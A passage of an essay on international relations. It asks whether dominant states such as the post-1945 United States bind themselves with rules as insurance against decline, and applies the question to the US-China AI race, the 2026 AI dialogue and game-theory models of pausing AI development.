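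Chinese officials might insist, for example, that the army, the police and the party each approve any large use of autonomous weapons. But an official who proposes this to a colleague risks being reported for disloyalty, so each may wait for someone else to speak. American senators can at least argue for such limits in public. Even if the Chinese officials succeeded, they would have little reason to protect anyone but themselves. They could agree to keep AI surveillance away from one another's families while continuing to use it on everyone else.

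## Whether leading states expect to lose their lead

A state such as the United States or China loses its lead through wars or decades of slower growth, not elections, and the people who govern it have usually left office before the decline hurts them. A government that limited its country's power as insurance against decline would therefore mostly protect its successors. G. John Ikenberry, an American political scientist, argued that dominant states do this anyway, and that the United States did it on a large scale after the Second World War.

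### The American settlement after 1945

In *After Victory* (2001), Ikenberry argues that a state left far stronger than the others by a great war can dominate them, withdraw, or try to turn its advantage into an order that will outlast it. Domination is hard to sustain because weaker states resist, and the advantage will shrink as they recover. Ikenberry therefore expects a far-sighted winner to offer a bargain. The winner joins institutions that limit how it uses its power, and the weaker states accept rules that the winner has largely written. The weaker states get some protection against domination and abandonment. The winner needs less coercion now, and the rules should still favour it when it can no longer impose them.

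In 1945 the United States made roughly half of the world's manufactured goods and was the only country with an atomic bomb. Over the next few years it helped found the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the NATO alliance. Ikenberry thinks other countries trusted it partly because it was a democracy. They could watch the US government make decisions and lobby for different ones, which they could not do with the Soviet government.

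Voting rules can preserve a state's influence as its lead shrinks, as they have at the IMF. Members vote in proportion to their financial shares, and the American portion of the votes has fallen from about a third to about a sixth. But the majority needed to change the shares rose from 80% to 85%, so the United States can still block a change.

There is less evidence that American leaders were thinking about their own decline. In 1948 George Kennan, the head of planning at the State Department, wrote in a passage about Asia that the United States had half the world's wealth and 6.3% of its people, and that its real task was to maintain that disparity. Bill Clinton came much closer to the insurance argument, but only in 2003, almost three years after he left the presidency. In a speech at Yale, he recommended building a world with rules that Americans would like to live under once they were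 no longer the only superpower.

### Rules the United States could leave

Realists, who hold that states mainly pursue power and security, doubt that institutions restrain a great power at all. John Mearsheimer argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little effect of their own. Randall Schweller, reviewing *After Victory* in 2001, objected that fear of the Soviet Union explained Western unity better than American self-restraint did.

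The details of the postwar settlement partly support this objection. When the United States accepted the authority of the International Court of Justice in 1946, the Senate excluded domestic matters "as determined by the United States". The NATO treaty obliges each member to help an ally under attack, but only with the action that member thinks necessary. Congress never approved the charter of a proposed International Trade Organization, and President Truman gave up on it in 1950.

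The United States also broke or abandoned rules that became too restrictive. In 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold, the central American promise in the postwar monetary system. When Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice over American support for rebels in the 1980s, the United States withdrew from the case and ended its general acceptance of the court's authority. Even so, it followed many of the rules for decades, and allies that could not force it to comply built their defence and trade policies around those rules.

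The years since January 2025 are a better test, because China has become a much stronger competitor. If leading states value rules as insurance, they should value them more as their lead shrinks. Instead, the Trump administration left the World Health Organization and in January 2026 ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies. That month Trump threatened eight NATO allies with tariffs for opposing his plan to acquire Greenland, though he soon backed down. The administration stayed in the IMF, where it has a veto, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in 2025 that he wanted to expand American leadership there.

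Trade is the clearest case of restraint coming from American courts rather than international rules, as Elster's doubts about outside enforcement would suggest. In April 2025 Trump imposed tariffs on nearly every country, many of them above the limits that the United States had accepted in the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO could not give a final ruling because American governments had long blocked new appointments to its appeals body, which stopped working in 2019. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs, holding that the emergency law Trump had used did not authorise them. He then imposed new ones under another statute.

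This record supports the realists on whether the rules bind the United States, but it is weaker evidence of what American leaders expect. An administration that foresaw decline might still leave an organisation that it thought was helping China to rise, since rules that favour a rival would give the United States little protection after its decline. Most of the institutions have also continued without full American support, so a weaker United States might return to them, although the remaining members could then set the terms.

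### Offering up a monopoly

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic weapons, which no other country had. American officials knew that this monopoly would end and disagreed mainly about when.

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the government's wartime science, warned in 1944 that a capable country could catch up with the United States within three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years, partly because he believed it lacked good uranium. In October 1946, the CIA's predecessor expected the Soviets to have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. They first tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

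Such differences change how much a monopoly is worth. If an official values each year at 0.9 times the one before, a 20-year monopoly covers about 88% of the total value he places on the future. A four-year monopoly covers about 34%, giving him far more reason to ask what will protect his country afterwards. Bush and Conant wanted international control, while Groves put more trust in secrecy and in buying up the world's uranium. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told Truman in September 1945 that whether the Russians needed four years or twenty was less important than whether they would be willing partners when they succeeded.

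Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee to design a proposal, advised by a board under David Lilienthal. Their report, published in March 1946, stated that the American advantage was temporary and that the country should use it now to obtain an agreement. They did not think inspectors could police a ban if every country ran its own uranium plants, so they proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the mines and operate all the dangerous plants itself. It would spread the plants among many countries, so if one government seized those on its territory, others would have plants too and would know they had to respond.

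Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations in June. Baruch added automatic punishment for violators and insisted that no Security Council member could veto that punishment. Under his version, the Authority would first survey every country's uranium and take control of the mines and plants. The United States would release its knowledge in stages. It would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working.

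The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would sign a ban on atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months, and negotiators would work out the controls separately. Only the United States had atomic weapons, and it would have had to destroy them before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

Each side was asking the other to be vulnerable first. Under Baruch's plan, foreigners would map Soviet mines and industry while the Americans kept their bombs. Most members of the new Authority would probably side with Washington, and the Soviet Union would lose the veto that protected it from them. Even after the plan's last step, American scientists would know how to build a bomb and Soviet scientists would not. Moscow also had reason to doubt that the United States would complete the plan. The Americans tested two bombs at Bikini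 Atoll in July, and in August Congress made it a crime to share atomic secrets even with Britain.

On 30 December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the talks produced no agreement. A fairer order of steps might not have saved the talks. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945, and the historian David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if the Americans had been more open with him.

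The United States offered to put atomic energy under international control partly because it expected to lose its monopoly on the bomb, which the Acheson-Lilienthal report gave as a reason to act quickly. The Americans also feared an arms race that would endanger everyone. But a leader that is sure to lose its monopoly soon has little to offer in a bargain. Stalin could reject the plan, wait a few years and have a bomb without any inspectors. The expected loss of the monopoly therefore made the Americans willing to bargain, though not to disarm first, and made the Soviet Union less willing to bargain.

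### What Washington and Beijing say about AI

American officials say they intend to keep their country's lead in AI. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a national security imperative. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said that the United States was proud to lead the world in "superintelligence", his preferred word for AI, and opposed any "globalist regulation" of it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent told CNBC the same week that keeping the lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that he thought China was probably "many years behind" with its own chips.

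China's leaders describe their country as behind in AI but catching up. A 2017 national plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China had to face its gaps in basic theory and key technologies and redouble its efforts. Chinese policy also strongly emphasises spreading AI through factories, hospitals and government offices. A country that expects to benefit mainly from using AI may care less about who builds the most capable model first.

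Estimates of the American lead over China depend heavily on the measure used. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Stanford's AI Index put the American lead in Arena's user ratings at only 2.7% in March. That is about 40 rating points, so voters would choose the American model about 56% of the time.

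The gap in computing power is much larger. In Epoch's 2025 data on large AI computing clusters, the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance and China about 15%, though the data covered only part of the world's supply. More computing power lets a country run more experiments and serve more users. It could matter most if AI systems take over research, because the country with more chips could run more of those systems.

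Neither Washington nor Beijing has strong grounds for certainty about who will lead in AI. The United States has the better position, but rivals have stayed within about a year of it. Like company executives, political leaders also have reason to sound more confident than they are. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The restriction suggests some worry in Washington, since a government certain of a permanent lead would have little need for it.

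In Ehrlich and Becker's terms, export controls on advanced chips are self-protection rather than self-insurance. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump suggested in a Fox News interview that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. That plan is meant to keep the United States ahead. Two rivals who each expect to win could still exchange a small promise like the one that works in Moorhouse's race for 10,000 units, but neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly proposed one.

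### Talks inside a trade truce

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI dangers they share. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to new AI safety talks (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which differ mainly in what they call the technology. Washington called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing called them the "AI Dialogue".

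On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for better coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent then said the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

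VOA points out that this understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would have to decide which operations are major and how much a person must do to count as involved, since even an officer who approves a machine's list of 500 targets in a minute is involved in some sense. In 2024, by contrast, Xi and President Biden included a narrower principle in their official statements, that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

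According to UDN's Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the September talks, and the next session was due on 27 November. It is unclear whether that session took place as planned. In a Caixin opinion article published on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri urged the two countries to turn next to what developers must do before they release a system.

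A channel for reporting AI incidents is useful to both countries however strong they are, because each would rather hear about an escaped system than mistake its actions for an attack. Both therefore have a reason to keep the channel open after a power shift. But it wouldn't protect whichever country fell behind, because it can't constrain what either government does. A government that caused an embarrassing incident might also prefer to keep quiet.

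Holding the talks within the trade negotiations brings in senior officials, but it also means that disputes over tariffs and chips could disrupt them. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### When a leader would rather stop

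A state that does not expect to lose the race to superintelligence may still fear what winning would bring. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that this would make the race extremely dangerous for the leader. Rivals would have reason to attack the leader before it finished. A system able to defeat great powers could also destroy the state that built it if people lost control of it. A system that stayed under control would give whoever commanded it enormous domestic power, which could end American democracy.

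Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two sides are in a trust dilemma. Each side prefers that both hold back, and will race only if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman believe inspectors could verify restraint because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Such a clear difference looks doubtful in 2026, when the companies building the most capable models sell them to businesses and the public.

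Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how much a state would have to fear disaster before it preferred to stop. Their model has a frontrunner and a laggard, and each either pauses or races. A safe victory is worth 1. A safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so W = 1 means that the loser gets nothing. Losing control of the system costs both sides C. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing that disaster, while one that pauses and wins has none. Each state's expected payoff is

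chance of winning × [s − (1 − s)C] + chance of losing × [t(1 − W) − (1 − t)C]

Here s is the state's chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, and t is its rival's chance if the rival wins. Each chance is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

Racing improves a state's odds against a rival that pauses. By how much depends on what Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty (σ). If the two states are evenly matched, the loser gets nothing and σ is 0.1, each has a 50% chance of winning when both pause. A state that breaks the pause raises its chance to about 82%, but only 85% of those wins avoid disaster. Breaking the pause stops being worthwhile once disaster would be more than 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good (C > 1.6). These results are new calculations from the paper's formulas.

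A state whose rival is already racing is much harder to persuade to pause. If it pauses alone, its chance of winning falls to 18% and most of the danger remains, so it will pause only if C is above 8.9. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, and the result depends on what each side expects the other to do.

| Uncertainty (σ) | Winner's advantage (W) | C above which a mutual pause is stable | C above which a state pauses even if its rival races |
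|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Greater uncertainty makes restraint easier because a state gains less by rushing. With σ at 0.2, breaking a mutual pause raises a state's chance of winning only from 50% to 68%. Reducing the winner's advantage also helps because it makes losing more tolerable. Credible signals of restraint from the likely winner could therefore make it easier for both sides to stop.

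A confident frontrunner is more willing to pause, contrary to what the insurance argument predicts. If it has an 88% chance of winning when both sides pause, it gains little from racing and would rather keep the pause even if disaster did it no harm beyond the lost victory. The laggard could raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing, so it would break the pause unless C was above 3.6. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

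They describe near-parity as the most dangerous position, which is true in the sense that a race can be stable there even when both sides greatly fear disaster. But a race is hardest to avoid when the frontrunner has about a 79% chance of winning. Racing is then the only stable outcome until C reaches 3.1, compared with 1.6 at parity. The laggard is desperate enough to race, and the frontrunner is not far enough ahead to ignore the laggard.

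Several simplifications in the model make stopping look easier than it would be. Roussel and colleagues describe σ partly as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always builds it. A pause also removes all the danger and still ends with a winner, so it resembles careful development more than a lasting ban. Each state can see the other's choice only in the sense that the model looks for choices neither would regret. The model leaves out cheating, inspection and changes of mind.

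How much leaders fear disaster matters more than any of this. Roussel and colleagues think that fear is growing, citing the open letters of 2023, President Biden's order requiring developers to share test results, and the creation of government safety institutes. But Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. In Shenzhen, he called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", according to VOA. A president who believes that probably puts C too low for a pause, whatever the researchers around him think.

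### States that already need protection

Most countries have no frontier AI developer and little prospect of one. They are already in the weak position that leading states would have to imagine, and many of them already want international rules. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly global dialogue. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel can inform governments but has no power to constrain anyone.

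In the bargain Ikenberry describes, weaker states cooperated with the United States in return for American restraint. The United States wanted bases, trading partners and allies against the Soviet Union, and could get them more easily by consent. AI developers also need foreign customers, electricity and data centre sites, and their chips depend on suppliers in several countries. Smaller states could offer some of these on condition that the leader accept inspections, share some of its gains or promise not to threaten them. A neutral state could also host inspectors or hold the kind of deposit that Patell and Guest propose.

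Some of these offers are weak because a country that hosts data centres depends on whoever supplies the chips. According to HeadTopics, the American rule of November 2026 requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. Hosts can turn the chips away, but Washington can also block shipments, and developers can build elsewhere.

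Suppliers of scarce chips and chipmaking equipment have more to bargain with. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea makes much of the specialised memory used with them. These suppliers' advantage will shrink if the United States and China build more of the supply chain at home. Like South Africa's last white government, they would do better to negotiate while the other side still needs them.

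So far, the Netherlands has mostly used its position to support American policy, by refusing to let ASML sell its best machines to China. Threatening the United States would be much harder, because ASML makes a crucial part of those machines in California, and the US government could block its export. The threat would be stronger if Taiwan and South Korea joined in, but both rely on the United States for their defence.
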